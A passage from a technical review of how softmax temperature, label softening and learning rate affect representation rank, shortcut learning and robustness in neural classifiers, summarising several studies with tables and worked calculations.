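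A network trained at a high softmax temperature can end up more confident than one trained normally. *Softmax Tempering for Training Neural Machine Translation Models* (2020) describes this in translation models that use the temperature only during training. The temperature smooths the output probabilities, and the model learns larger logits to compensate. When the temperature is removed, these larger logits make the probabilities sharper than those of a normally trained model.

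Changing the temperature only after training, by contrast, leaves the features as they were.

### Counting the directions in a layer

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, argue that a high training temperature makes a network represent pictures in fewer independent directions. To count the directions in a layer, they collect its activations in a matrix A, with one row per unit and one column per picture. The singular values σᵢ of A measure the strength of its independent directions, as in the theory of gradient starvation. The numerical rank counts the singular values above a threshold γ:

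rank(A) = number of i for which σᵢ(A) > γ

Numerical rank counts only the singular values above a threshold, because real activations almost never have a singular value of exactly zero. Masarczyk and colleagues use the default threshold in PyTorch, a standard software library. It depends on the largest singular value and the size of the matrix, and for 50,000 images in single precision it is about 0.6 per cent of the largest singular value. A low numerical rank therefore means that a few directions are far stronger than the rest, though weaker ones may still exist.

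### Neural collapse and the rank-deficit bias

Neural collapse is the natural benchmark for the rank of the logits. Many classifiers approach this pattern when training continues after they have fitted every training example. In the last hidden layer, all examples of a class move towards a single point, the class mean. The class means spread out until every pair is separated by the same angle, and the last layer's weights line up with them. Three class means form an equilateral triangle, which needs two dimensions, and four form a regular tetrahedron, which needs three. In general, C class means need C − 1 dimensions, so the logits have rank C − 1.

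Masarczyk and colleagues found that networks trained at high temperatures had hidden representations of much lower rank, which they call the rank-deficit bias. They trained standard image networks (VGG-19 and four sizes of ResNet) and a fully connected network with eight hidden layers. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the full ImageNet and a 100-class subset of it. They kept most settings the same across temperatures, but on the two ImageNet datasets they changed the learning rate and the number of epochs to offset slower learning.

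The table compares training at T = 1 with the highest temperature reported for each network. The "probe loss" in the last column measures how much information the final layers have lost about a different task.

| Dataset | Network | Highest T | C − 1 | Logit rank, T = 1 → highest T | Probe loss, T = 1 → highest T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 9 | 9 → 9 | 8% → 52% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 200 | 99 | 99 → 57 | 10% → 43% |
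| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 200 | 99 | 99 → 61 | 12% → 50% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-19 | 100 | 99 | 74 → 45 | 69% → 69% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 1,000 | 999 | 512 → 122 | 5% → 23% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 999 | 947 → 128 | 5% → 22% |

The rank of ResNet-34 on ImageNet cannot exceed 512, because its last hidden layer has only 512 units.

The rank fell sharply only at very high temperatures. On CIFAR-100, both ResNets kept the full rank of 99 at T = 10 and had ranks of 94 and 90 at T = 100. With ten classes, the rank never fell below 9 in any network. The effect was weaker but still present when the researchers replaced cross-entropy with a squared error on the softmax outputs, which lowered the rank of ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 from 99 to 95.

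A network can separate 100 classes with logits of rank 57 because the softmax is nonlinear and can turn low-rank logits into full-rank probabilities. Masarczyk and colleagues prove that rank 2 is enough for any number of classes if the logits are large enough. One such solution places the classes evenly around a circle and makes each logit proportional to the cosine of the angle between the picture's direction and the class's. With 100 classes, neighbours on the circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so the correct logit has to reach about 1,490 to exceed the next largest by 2.94. Under neural collapse, a correct logit of 2.9 gives the same gap.

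### Why a few directions take over

A high temperature makes the initial probabilities almost uniform for every picture, and the network can lower its loss only by enlarging the logits. The logit matrix is the product of the last layer's weights W and the activations A that enter it:

M = WA

M grows if the singular values of W or A grow. It also grows if the two matrices align, so that W most amplifies the directions in which A is already strongest. In the fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, Masarczyk and colleagues observed strong alignment early in high-temperature training and almost none at T = 1.

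The alignment began with the strongest direction and occurred in several layers at once, which compounds the growth. If every layer doubles one direction and leaves another unchanged, the second is 1/256 as strong as the first after eight layers and may no longer count toward the numerical rank. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a single singular value grew at first, and two more began to grow around the eighth epoch. In the meantime, the numerical rank of the activations fell sharply.

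A collapse of this kind is hard to undo. The gradient for a layer's weights is the product of the error signals D at its output and the activations at its input:

gradient = DAᵀ, so rank(gradient) ≤ rank(A)

If the incoming activations span only three directions, an update can change only how the layer responds to those three. The inequality strictly applies to the exact rank, but the measured numerical ranks of activations and gradients also fell together.

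Later theoretical work supports the idea that strong directions outgrow weak ones, though it finds a cause in depth. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, study a simplified model in which L weight matrices act on features that training can choose freely, with hard labels and no weight decay. For a particular starting arrangement and small logits, each singular value a of the logit matrix grows at a rate roughly proportional to

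a^(2L/(L + 1))

With L = 3, the exponent is 1.5, so a direction twice as strong as another grows 2.8 times as fast and the gap between them widens. Unequal directions gradually become more equal with L = 1, where the exponent is 1.

In the same model, neural collapse is unstable when the sum of the singular values, in the model's rescaled units, is below (K − 1)(L − 1)/(L + 1) for K classes, which is 7.5 for K = 16 and L = 3. Garrod and colleagues do not vary the temperature, but dividing the logits by T in their equations multiplies this threshold by T, so it would be 750 at T = 100. A network trained at a higher temperature therefore needs much larger logits before neural collapse becomes stable, and the gap between its strongest directions and the others can widen as the logits grow.

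Low-rank solutions also produce larger logits than neural collapse for parameters of the same total size. Garrod and colleagues calculate that the logits of a solution with r equally strong directions are ((K − 1)/r)^(L/2) times as large. With 100 classes, L = 3 and r = 25, the factor is 7.9. However, these solutions separate the classes less evenly, so they increase confidence but reduce discrimination. In the limit of infinite depth, and under further assumptions about the solution, the optimum is the circle of classes described above.

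Greater width counteracts this effect. In very wide networks with random starting weights, the singular values begin to grow at nearly equal rates, which favours neural collapse. Garrod and colleagues also tested ResNet-20 with extra fully connected layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. At a fixed temperature, adding more layers lowered the rank, and making them wider generally raised it. The rank-deficit bias is therefore not specific to temperature, even if changing the temperature is a convenient way to produce it.

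### Accuracy on ordinary and shifted data

The ranks matter for robustness only if they affect how a network performs on new data, and the evidence for this depends on the kind of new data. Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and used linear probes to classify house numbers from the SVHN dataset. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the activations of one layer while the network stays fixed. The probe loss is the relative drop in accuracy from the best layer to the last one. If the probe on the best layer reaches 80 per cent accuracy, a probe loss of 50 per cent means that the probe on the last layer reaches only 40 per cent.

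High temperatures raised this loss in every ResNet, even where accuracy on the original task was comparable. The networks also needed fewer layers for the original task at high temperatures. In ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, probes reached 99 per cent of the final accuracy only at the last layer when T = 1, but after 72 per cent of the layers when T = 200. At T = 200, the remaining layers mostly discarded information that the original labels did not require.

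The rank of the logits cannot fully explain the lost information. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 kept all nine directions while its probe loss rose from 8 to 52 per cent. On CIFAR-100, raising the temperature from 1 to 10 left the rank at 99 but increased the probe loss from 10 to 30 per cent. The relevant changes may be in the hidden layers, or in the relative strength of directions that all remain above the threshold.

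Masarczyk and colleagues also tested whether networks could recognise that a picture came from an unfamiliar dataset, and networks trained at high temperature did better. For ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and shown pictures from CIFAR-10, a high temperature raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.64 to 0.77. A compact representation seems to help a network detect an unfamiliar picture but leave less information for classifying it.

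A third kind of test degrades the images, for example with blur or noise, but keeps their labels. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained ResNet-50 from scratch at temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and tested every network on original and corrupted images. The table gives the accuracy at four of these temperatures.

| Test pictures | T = 1 | T = 10 | T = 30 | T = 100 |
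|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 94.3% | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 72.5% | 73.9% | 74.9% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-100, original | 74.6% | 78.2% | 78.3% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 46.5% | 50.7% | 50.2% | 49.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, original | 62.9% | 64.7% | 63.6% | 61.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, corrupted | 18.7% | 21.7% | 21.3% | 18.8% |

Moderate temperatures raised accuracy on both kinds of picture, by up to about 4 points. This is consistent with the probe results, because recognising a blurred dog uses the same classes as recognising a sharp one, whereas reading house numbers needs information that a classifier of animals and vehicles can discard. Xuan and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer that had been pre-trained on a large dataset. It showed little or no gain, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell slightly, from 90.8 per cent at T = 1 to 89.1 per cent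 at T = 100.

Xuan and colleagues also report a large gain in robustness to adversarial attacks, but much of it is probably an artefact of the enlarged logits. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a gradient-based attack rose from 0 with training at T = 1 to 94.3 per cent with training at T = 100. Under a second attack, which in its usual form compares the logits directly, it rose only from 19.2 to 37.3 per cent. They ran both attacks at T = 1 so that the temperature would not weaken the gradients. But with logit gaps in the hundreds, the softmax at T = 1 returns a confidence of almost exactly 1, so the gradient used by the first attack vanishes.

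### Temperature, initial logits and learning rate

Raising the temperature at a fixed learning rate changes several things at once. The chain rule gives an exact equivalence for plain gradient descent without weight decay. Training at temperature T produces the same network outputs as training at T = 1 with two changes to the last layer:

- its starting weights and biases are T times smaller
- its learning rate is T² times smaller

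At T = 100, the last layer's learning rate is 10,000 times smaller and its starting weights are 100 times smaller, so it learns 100 times more slowly relative to the size of those weights. The hidden layers also initially learn about 100 times more slowly, because the error signals reach them through the smaller last-layer weights. A higher temperature therefore both shrinks the initial logits and slows learning throughout the network.

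Masarczyk and colleagues attribute the rank deficit to the size of the initial logits, measured by the logit norm (the square root of the sum of all squared logits). They started the fully connected network from random weights of different sizes, and smaller weights gave smaller initial logits and a lower final rank. When they adjusted the temperature so that every version began with the same logit norm after division by T, the final ranks became nearly equal. The adjustment worked in only one direction, because lowering the temperature could not restore a high rank in a network that started from very small weights. The activations in such a network already had a low rank before training.

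The initial logit norm also explains why VGG-19 had a reduced rank even at T = 1, since its initial logits are orders of magnitude smaller than those of the ResNets. Lowering the temperature until VGG-19 matched the initial norm of ResNet-18 weakened the collapse, but the two networks still learned different solutions. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within a layer, prevented the collapse in the fully connected network even when the initial logits were small. The logit norm is therefore a useful guide within one architecture but not across architectures.

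In an earlier study, *Temperature check*, Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020) found that temperature mattered most. They used a special initialisation to vary the temperature and the initial logit norm independently. In a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, test accuracy depended strongly on the temperature, but hardly at all on the initial norm unless that norm was very large. The networks were similarly confident at the end of training, so final confidence did not explain the differences in accuracy.

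One study measured rank and the other measured accuracy, so both conclusions may be right. Measuring rank across Agarwala and colleagues' combinations of temperature and initial norm would show whether the conclusions conflict.

The learning rate complicates both comparisons. Early in training, a network behaves almost like a linear model, and Agarwala and colleagues show that its progress then depends on the learning rate η only through

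η/T²

Raising T from 1 to 100 at a fixed η slows this phase by a factor of 10,000. A network trained at a higher temperature also begins to change its features sooner, relative to its progress on the task. In the residual network, the best learning rate grew in proportion to T. Masarczyk and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so some of the difference in rank on those datasets may come from a learning rate that did not suit the temperature.

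Tuning the softmax temperature can improve ordinary accuracy. In Agarwala and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, ResNet-50 reached 77.4 per cent at a temperature of about 3.3, compared with 76.5 per cent in ordinary training and 77.2 per cent with label smoothing. The best temperature varied widely between architectures. For the residual network on CIFAR-10, it was about 100 without batch normalisation and about 0.1 with it.

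### Low rank and shortcuts

A lower rank does not by itself show that a network has kept the shortcut and discarded the core feature. In Chidambaram and Ge's ten-class MNIST experiment, each digit had its own background colour. A network that used only the colour could give logits of rank 9, and so could a network that used only the shape. Most shortcut benchmarks, including Waterbirds and CelebA, have two classes, and the logits of any classifier that reaches neural collapse on them have rank 1. Any informative loss of rank would have to occur in the hidden layers.

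The mechanism suggests that features that are weak early in training are at risk, because stronger directions grow faster. A shortcut such as colour is often among the strong directions, and a high temperature could then leave the core feature too weak to affect the network's predictions. If the core feature is stronger, the same process would suppress the shortcut.

Temperature also changes how much exceptions to the shortcut contribute to the gradient. Suppose that 5 per cent of the examples contradict the shortcut, and that a network relying on it has a margin of −3 on these and 3 on the rest. At T = 1, the exceptions supply 51 per cent of the total gradient magnitude. At T = 10, they supply only 7 per cent, because the network now has low confidence on all the examples and the majority outweighs the exceptions. Xuan and colleagues describe this tendency more generally, with low temperatures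 concentrating training on misclassified examples and high ones spreading it evenly. The effect is temporary, because the exceptions again supply 51 per cent once the margins grow to −30 and 30. By then, however, the network may have built its features around the shortcut.

George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022) provide the closest experimental evidence in *Lazy vs hasty*. They multiplied the change in a network's outputs since the start of training by a factor α, which acts much like 1/T, and divided the learning rate by α². With α = 100, the features barely changed during training, while with α = 1 they changed as usual. At equal average progress, learning favored easy examples more in the α = 1 network, including examples that fit an easily learned spurious feature. A high temperature also encourages early changes in the features, so it might strengthen this effect. But the experiments concern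 the order in which a network learns examples, and a network that learns the shortcut first may still learn the core feature later.

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that high learning rates made networks both easier to compress and less reliant on spurious features. Compressibility is not the same as low rank, but the result is a counterexample to the idea that a more compact network must rely more on shortcuts. Barsbey and colleagues attribute the robustness partly to confident mistakes on examples that contradict the shortcut. A high temperature makes such mistakes less confident for the same logits, so it might remove some of this benefit unless the learning rate also rises.

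No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured reliance on a known shortcut across several training temperatures. A useful experiment would train networks on Waterbirds at T = 1, 10 and 100, tune the learning rate separately at each temperature, and record worst-group accuracy and the rank of every hidden layer. Linear probes for the bird and the background could then show which of the two the collapsed layers no longer encode.

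## Setting confidence separately for each example

Label smoothing, logit penalties and softmax temperature usually treat all examples of a class alike. In the Waterbirds dataset, a network can classify a landbird on land from the background alone, but it can learn about the bird itself from a landbird on water. If a training method could distinguish these examples, it could lower the target confidence for landbirds on land and keep it at 1 for landbirds on water.

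Few datasets record which examples a shortcut solves. Researchers therefore train a biased model that is likely to rely on shortcuts, and treat its confident predictions as a sign that a shortcut is present. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) applied this idea to language tasks with known shortcuts. When the biased model predicts an example well, the method makes a separate teacher's output probabilities for that example less certain, then trains the final network on them. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) uses a shallow model as the biased one, so researchers don't have to identify the shortcut in advance.

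The latter paper also describes a simpler option, which multiplies each example's loss by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the biased model gives to the correct class. At p = 0.99, this shrinks the gradient a hundredfold but leaves the target confidence at 1, whereas a softened label lowers the target confidence.

### Soft Label Encoding

He, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding*, use a single teacher both to find the shortcut examples and to set their labels. They first fine-tune a pre-trained language model on ordinary hard labels and then freeze it. If its confidence c in a training example exceeds a threshold of about 0.9, they calculate a "shortcut degree":

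s = log(c + 0.2) / log(1.48)

A confidence of 0.90 gives s = 0.24, and 0.99 gives 0.44. The researchers chose the two constants to spread out the narrow range of high confidences and to lower these examples' labels to about 0.6.

Next, they add a dummy class to the task. In a three-class task, the label (0, 1, 0) becomes (0, 1 − s, 0, s). For an example with a teacher confidence of 0.99, s is 0.444, which leaves a target of 0.556 for the correct class. Examples below the threshold keep their hard labels. The researchers train a new network, the student, on hard labels for two epochs and then on the altered labels. To get the student's prediction, they ignore the dummy class and take the most probable real class.

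The dummy class makes Soft Label Encoding quite different from label smoothing. With three classes and a target of 0.556, label smoothing would give each wrong class 0.222, and the loss would be lowest when the correct logit exceeded each wrong one by log(0.556/0.222) = 0.92. Soft Label Encoding gives the wrong classes 0, so the target confidence among the real classes is still 1, and the gap between the correct logit and a wrong one has no finite optimum. Only the gap between the correct class and the dummy class has one, log(0.556/0.444) = 0.22.

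He and colleagues argue that the altered labels weaken the link between the shortcut and the correct class, which forces the student to use other features. But the labels alone do not rule out reliance on the shortcut, because the student could match them by using the shortcut to predict both the correct class and the dummy class.

### Accuracy on ordinary and shifted test sets

He and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In MNLI, the network classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A common shortcut is to predict that the first sentence implies the second when they share many words, which fails on pairs such as "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". The HANS test set contains sentence pairs built to test for such shortcuts. In FEVER, the network classifies whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or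 is insufficient to do either. Two "symmetric" test sets, with 717 and 712 hand-made pairs, test whether the network relies on cues in the claim instead of comparing it with the evidence.

The table gives the accuracies for BERT-base, a standard pre-trained language model. Confidence regularisation is the method from *Mind the Trade-off*, and example reweighting multiplies the loss as described above.

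| Training method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric 1 | Symmetric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 84.5% | 62.4% | 85.6% | 55.1% | 62.2% |
| Example reweighting | 81.4% | 68.6% | 84.6% | 61.7% | 64.9% |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.3% | 69.1% | 86.4% | 60.5% | 66.2% |
| Soft Label Encoding | 81.2% | 68.1% | 87.5% | 60.3% | 66.9% |

Soft Label Encoding raised accuracy on all three shifted sets by about 5 to 6 points. It also raised ordinary accuracy on FEVER but lowered it by 3.3 points on MNLI. The older confidence regularisation did better on both MNLI and HANS. With RoBERTa-base, a related language model, Soft Label Encoding raised accuracy on the symmetric sets by 4.0 and 2.8 points and lowered it on FEVER by 0.2 points.

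These differences are somewhat uncertain. Sampling error alone is about 1.8 points for each accuracy on a symmetric set, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. He and colleagues also chose the confidence threshold from five values to get "the best debiasing effect", which suggests that the shifted test sets influenced the choice. The figures for the competing methods are the best ones from their original papers.

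An experiment on FEVER varied when the hard labels applied:

| Labels during the student's five epochs | FEVER | Symmetric 1 | Symmetric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered throughout | 86.6% | 57.7% | 63.9% |
| Hard for the first two | 87.5% | 60.3% | 66.9% |
| Hard for the last two | 87.1% | 57.8% | 64.4% |

Starting with hard labels gave the best results on every test, though the 2.6-point advantage on the first symmetric set is only 19 pairs. He and colleagues suggest that the student benefits from learning superficial features early, as long as the altered labels later stop it from relying on them alone.

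The gradients suggest, more specifically, that switching from hard labels to altered ones weakens whatever features made the student so confident. During the hard-label epochs, the dummy class is never correct, so its probability falls towards zero. If the student then gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and that class's target drops to 0.556, the gradient pushes the correct logit down with a magnitude of 0.43. This pressure lasts until the dummy class has taken its share of the probability. A student trained on the altered labels from the start would mostly avoid this phase. The delayed logit penalty on Colored MNIST may have worked in a similar way.

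### Does high confidence indicate a shortcut?

He et al. base their measure of shortcut use on the teacher's behaviour on FEVER. As the teacher began to converge, it was more than 90 per cent confident on over 90 per cent of the ordinary test set, but on only about 80 per cent of the shifted sets. They describe the ordinary set as a mixture of shortcut and difficult examples, and the shifted sets as mainly difficult examples. On this reading, the gap arises because shortcuts make the teacher over-confident.

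The gap is in the expected direction but too small to identify individual shortcut examples. If the teacher is over-confident on every shortcut example, 80 per cent of the difficult ones and 90 per cent of the ordinary set overall, half of that set must be shortcut examples. An example on which the teacher is over-confident then has a 56 per cent chance of being a shortcut example, compared with 50 per cent for one picked at random.

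If the training set resembles the ordinary test set, the method lowers the target for about nine in ten training examples, which is closer to smoothing almost all the targets than to selecting the examples that a shortcut solves.

The teacher's mistakes are a bigger problem. It was right on only 55.1 per cent of the first symmetric set, so if it was over-confident on 80 per cent, at least about a quarter of its answers were both confident and wrong. The published procedure lowers the target for any training example on which the teacher is confident, whether or not the teacher is correct. If the shortcut led the teacher to misclassify an exception with 99 per cent confidence, that exception would get the same softened label as an example the shortcut classifies correctly. Example reweighting avoids this error because it uses the biased model's probability for the correct class, which is low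 for such an exception.

A biased model can also be a poor predictor of what another network will learn. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this on MNLI and FEVER with two kinds of biased model, one that saw only part of the input and one with limited capacity. In about a third to a half of cases, the biased model could not predict the main model's behaviour, and the two based their decisions on significantly different parts of the input. They conclude that down-weighting the examples these models flag wastes training data. This objection applies less to Soft Label Encoding, whose teacher is as large as its student and sees the whole input, but such a teacher is also more likely to be confident for good reasons.

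### Confidence layer by layer in medical images

Planting a shortcut allows a more direct test, because the researchers know which network had access to it. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, trained two versions of ResNet-18 to detect a collapsed lung in 2,914 chest X-rays. One version trained on the original images, and the other on images with an added shortcut that matched the diagnosis perfectly. The shortcut was faint noise across the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square in a random place.

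They then attached a linear probe to each layer and measured how far the probe's predicted probability was from 0.5. On test images where the shortcut appeared equally often in both classes, the networks trained with a shortcut were more confident than those trained without one. The extra confidence was already extreme in the earliest layers when the shortcut was noise, but became large only in later layers when it was the squares, probably because a network needs more processing to recognise a shape than a texture.

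Much of this confidence was misplaced. After training with the noise shortcut, the network detected every collapsed lung when the noise indicated the correct diagnosis and none when it indicated the wrong one.

The signal also depended on which validation images the researchers used to decide when to stop training. It was noticeably weaker in DenseNet-121, a larger network, when the shortcut no longer predicted the diagnosis in those images. It became much stronger when the validation images contained the same shortcut as the training images, which is more likely when nobody knows the shortcut exists.

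The experiment supports the premise for whole networks, since training on a shortcut made a network more confident than an otherwise similar one. This is not enough for Soft Label Encoding, which compares examples within one network, because some examples are easy without a shortcut. A completely collapsed lung may be obvious on its own, just as a sentence and its plain negation obviously contradict each other. If the teacher is 99 per cent confident in such an example, the target falls to 0.556, just as it would if the teacher had used a shortcut. Boland and colleagues expected networks that did not use shortcuts to be less confident because diagnosis is difficult, and this reasoning does not apply to easy tasks.

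Their own remedy avoids the problem by training the teacher on a small set of images without the shortcut, about 20 per cent of the original training data, and excluding those images from the student's training. This teacher should be confident only when the disease itself is clear. The student learned from the usual labels and also matched the teacher's probabilities for each image, at the output and at several intermediate layers.

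The table shows the results on the X-rays with a perfect shortcut. It gives the share of diseased images detected when the shortcut agrees with the diagnosis, minus the share detected when the shortcut contradicts it. A value of 1 means that the shortcut fully determines whether disease is detected.

| Training | Noise | Fixed square | Moving square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
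| Teacher at the output only | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Low confidence in the intermediate layers, no teacher | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Teacher at the output and intermediate layers | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary, without a shortcut in the training data | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Using soft targets only at the output still left a large difference, even though the targets came from a teacher trained on data without the shortcut. Soft Label Encoding also changes only the output labels, so it may have the same problem.

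Pushing every intermediate probe towards equal class probabilities worked surprisingly well, given that uniform label smoothing failed on perfect shortcuts in smaller networks. This method limited confidence at intermediate layers instead of at the output. The balanced validation images also favoured networks that ignored the shortcut, although ordinary training used the same images and still failed. Suppressing confidence in everything lowered the difference but also lost some evidence of the disease. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.64 and 0.68 with low intermediate confidence, compared with 0.69 to 0.76 with the specialist teacher.

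### Confident mistakes at large learning rates

Barsbey and colleagues found a link between robustness and confident mistakes that seems to contradict all of this. They trained networks with different learning rates on datasets in which the core feature always determined the label and the shortcut was right for most examples. In their version of Colored MNIST, which uses all ten digits, the shortcut was colour, and it was misleading in 2.5 per cent of the training images. In MNIST-CIFAR, the shortcut was a handwritten digit next to a photograph, and it was misleading in 10 per cent. They measured accuracy on test images in which the shortcut was unrelated to the label.

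Learning rate had a large effect on accuracy in deep networks. Barsbey and colleagues report that ResNet-18's accuracy ranged from 68 to 92 per cent on Colored MNIST and from 26 to 48 per cent on MNIST-CIFAR, and that higher learning rates generally gave better results. ResNet-50's accuracy ranged from 56 to 86 per cent on Colored MNIST. The accuracy of a small fully connected network varied by only about 3 points on Colored MNIST and hardly at all on MNIST-CIFAR.

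In the proposed mechanism, the network first learns the shortcut, which is easier than the core feature. A large learning rate makes the parameters and logits grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident in the shortcut's answers. The loss almost vanishes on most examples, where the shortcut is right, but keeps growing on the exceptions, where it is wrong. Multiplying every logit by k makes the loss on an exception grow roughly in proportion to k, while the loss on the other examples shrinks exponentially.

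Higher confidence also raises the exceptions' share of the gradient, as in the temperature example. Suppose a two-class dataset has 2.5 per cent exceptions, and the shortcut gives a margin of −m on the exceptions and m on the other examples. The exceptions supply 6.5 per cent of the total gradient magnitude at m = 1 and 79 per cent at m = 5.

The combined gradient strengthens the shortcut when the margin m is below log(97.5/2.5) = 3.66 and weakens it when m is above that value. This may explain why step size matters. With small steps, the margin would approach 3.66 gradually and stay there while the network memorised the exceptions. A large step can take the margin past 3.66, and the gradient from the exceptions then strongly weakens the shortcut.

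Barsbey and colleagues found that test accuracy rose and fell with the largest share of the loss that came from exceptions at any point in training. This supports the mechanism but does not prove it, because the learning rate changes many other things too. They also tested the suggestion by Puli and colleagues that large learning rates work by keeping margins even. If so, the ratio of the average loss on ordinary examples to the average loss on exceptions should be closer to one at high learning rates. Instead, the ratio was lower at the high rate than at the low one, falling from 0.0039 to 0.0034 on Colored MNIST and from 0.0095 to 0.0000074 on Double MNIST, where a bright digit is the shortcut for a dimmer one. Both results are evidence against the suggestion, at least on these datasets.

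### Large learning rates compared with other regularisers

The next table gives the highest accuracy that ResNet-18 reached when Barsbey and colleagues varied one setting at a time. L1 and L2 regularisation penalise large weights, and L2 is the same kind of penalty as weight decay. Focal loss reduces the loss on examples that the network already classifies confidently, and ASAM is an optimiser designed to find flat minima.

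| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2% | 47.5% | 96.4% |
| Batch size | 90.3% | 46.2% | 96.6% |
| Momentum | 91.2% | 46.4% | 95.7% |
| L1 regularisation | 90.3% | 46.1% | 95.9% |
| L2 regularisation | 89.7% | 47.1% | 97.1% |
| Focal loss | 91.8% | 40.4% | 95.9% |
| ASAM | 91.0% | 34.1% | 95.8% |
| High learning rate with L2 regularisation | 94.3% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

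The learning rate was the best single setting on two of the three datasets, but most of the others came within about 2 points of it. According to Barsbey and colleagues, its distinguishing advantage was that it combined robustness with compressibility and greater use of the core feature more consistently than the alternatives. Adding L2 regularisation improved accuracy further on all three datasets. The comparison did not include label smoothing or a logit penalty. The table shows the best test result for each setting, so it gives little evidence of how easily an engineer could find that setting without unbiased test data.

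The mechanism needs exceptions, so it cannot help against a perfect shortcut.

### Which examples need low confidence, and when

Soft Label Encoding and large learning rates are compatible if low targets apply only to examples that the shortcut solves. A small calculation shows how much the choice of examples matters. It uses the two-class case with 2.5 per cent exceptions and a network that has so far learned only the shortcut. A lowered target gives the correct class 0.556 and the wrong class 0.444, without a dummy class. The table shows the shortcut margin at which the network would settle, and the average gradient that would then push it to learn a core feature that always agrees with the label.

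| Examples with a lowered target | Shortcut margin | Gradient towards the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.66 | 0.049 |
| All | 0.21 | 0.005 |
| Only those that the shortcut solves | 0.17 | 0.027 |
| Only the exceptions | 4.26 | 0.027 |

Lowering the target confidence for every example weakens the shortcut but also removes almost 90 per cent of the gradient towards the core feature. Lowering it only for examples where the shortcut works weakens the shortcut slightly more and keeps over half of that gradient. Lowering it only for examples where the shortcut fails makes the shortcut stronger than it is with hard labels. Labels should therefore never be softened because a biased model confidently gets an example wrong.

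Low targets can also overcorrect if they are kept until the end of training. Suppose a linear classifier has learned both features, and the target is 0.556 where the shortcut works and 0.95 for the exceptions. The best margins are then 0.22 and 2.94, so the core feature must contribute 1.58 and the shortcut −1.36. A typical background would therefore lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label. A similar effect may have contributed to the lower MNLI accuracy, although the dummy class makes the comparison inexact.

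The evidence on timing favours full confidence at the start of training. Barsbey and colleagues found that ResNet-18 gained almost the full benefit of a high learning rate when they used it for the first 1,000 steps and then reduced it. In Soft Label Encoding, hard labels helped in the first two epochs but made little difference in the last two. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) similarly starts with equal example weights and gradually moves them towards values that correct for the shortcut.

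A sensible procedure would therefore begin with hard labels and a large learning rate, so that the model makes confident mistakes on exceptions to the shortcut. It would then lower the targets only for examples that this biased model classifies confidently and correctly. If some shortcut-free data are available, a specialist teacher could exempt examples that are easy for legitimate reasons. None of the experiments described here combined these steps. A useful trial would compare the combined procedure with uniform smoothing at the same average target confidence.

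## Label smoothing as a defence against adversarial examples

Most of the experiments so far tested networks on data where a shortcut no longer worked. Researchers have also proposed label smoothing and penalties on large logits as defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. One explanation for why such small changes work is superposition, in which features share neurons and interfere with one another.

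A network can be robust to adversarial changes without being robust to a changed shortcut, and vice versa. Suppose the label is 1 or −1, and in the training data a shortcut feature always equals the label while a core feature always equals 0.1 times the label. An attacker can change each feature by up to 0.2. A linear classifier that uses only the shortcut is right on every attacked example, because the shortcut times the label never falls below 0.8, but it is wrong on every example when the shortcut reverses. A classifier that uses only the core feature is unaffected by the reversal, but the attacker can make it wrong on every example by changing the core feature times the label from 0.1 to −0.1.

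Training a network to resist attacks can make it rely more on a shortcut. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) analyse this for linear regression in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. An attack raises the loss by an amount that grows with the size of the weights, so training on attacked inputs favours small weights. If the attacker can change every input by the same maximum amount, this training, like weight decay, favours a shortcut whose values are larger than the core feature's.

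Moayeri and colleagues took 20 ImageNet networks trained against attacks, fitted a new last layer to each on Waterbirds, and measured the gap in accuracy between birds in usual and unusual surroundings. The gap was larger than in ordinarily trained networks for all ten networks trained against attacks limited in total size, and for six of the ten trained against attacks limited at each pixel. In another experiment, they gave CIFAR-10 pictures a faint red or green tint that indicated the label. Accuracy under attack was higher when the tint was more reliable, as long as the test pictures kept it. High accuracy under attack is therefore no evidence that a network has avoided a shortcut.

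### The proposal to replace adversarial training

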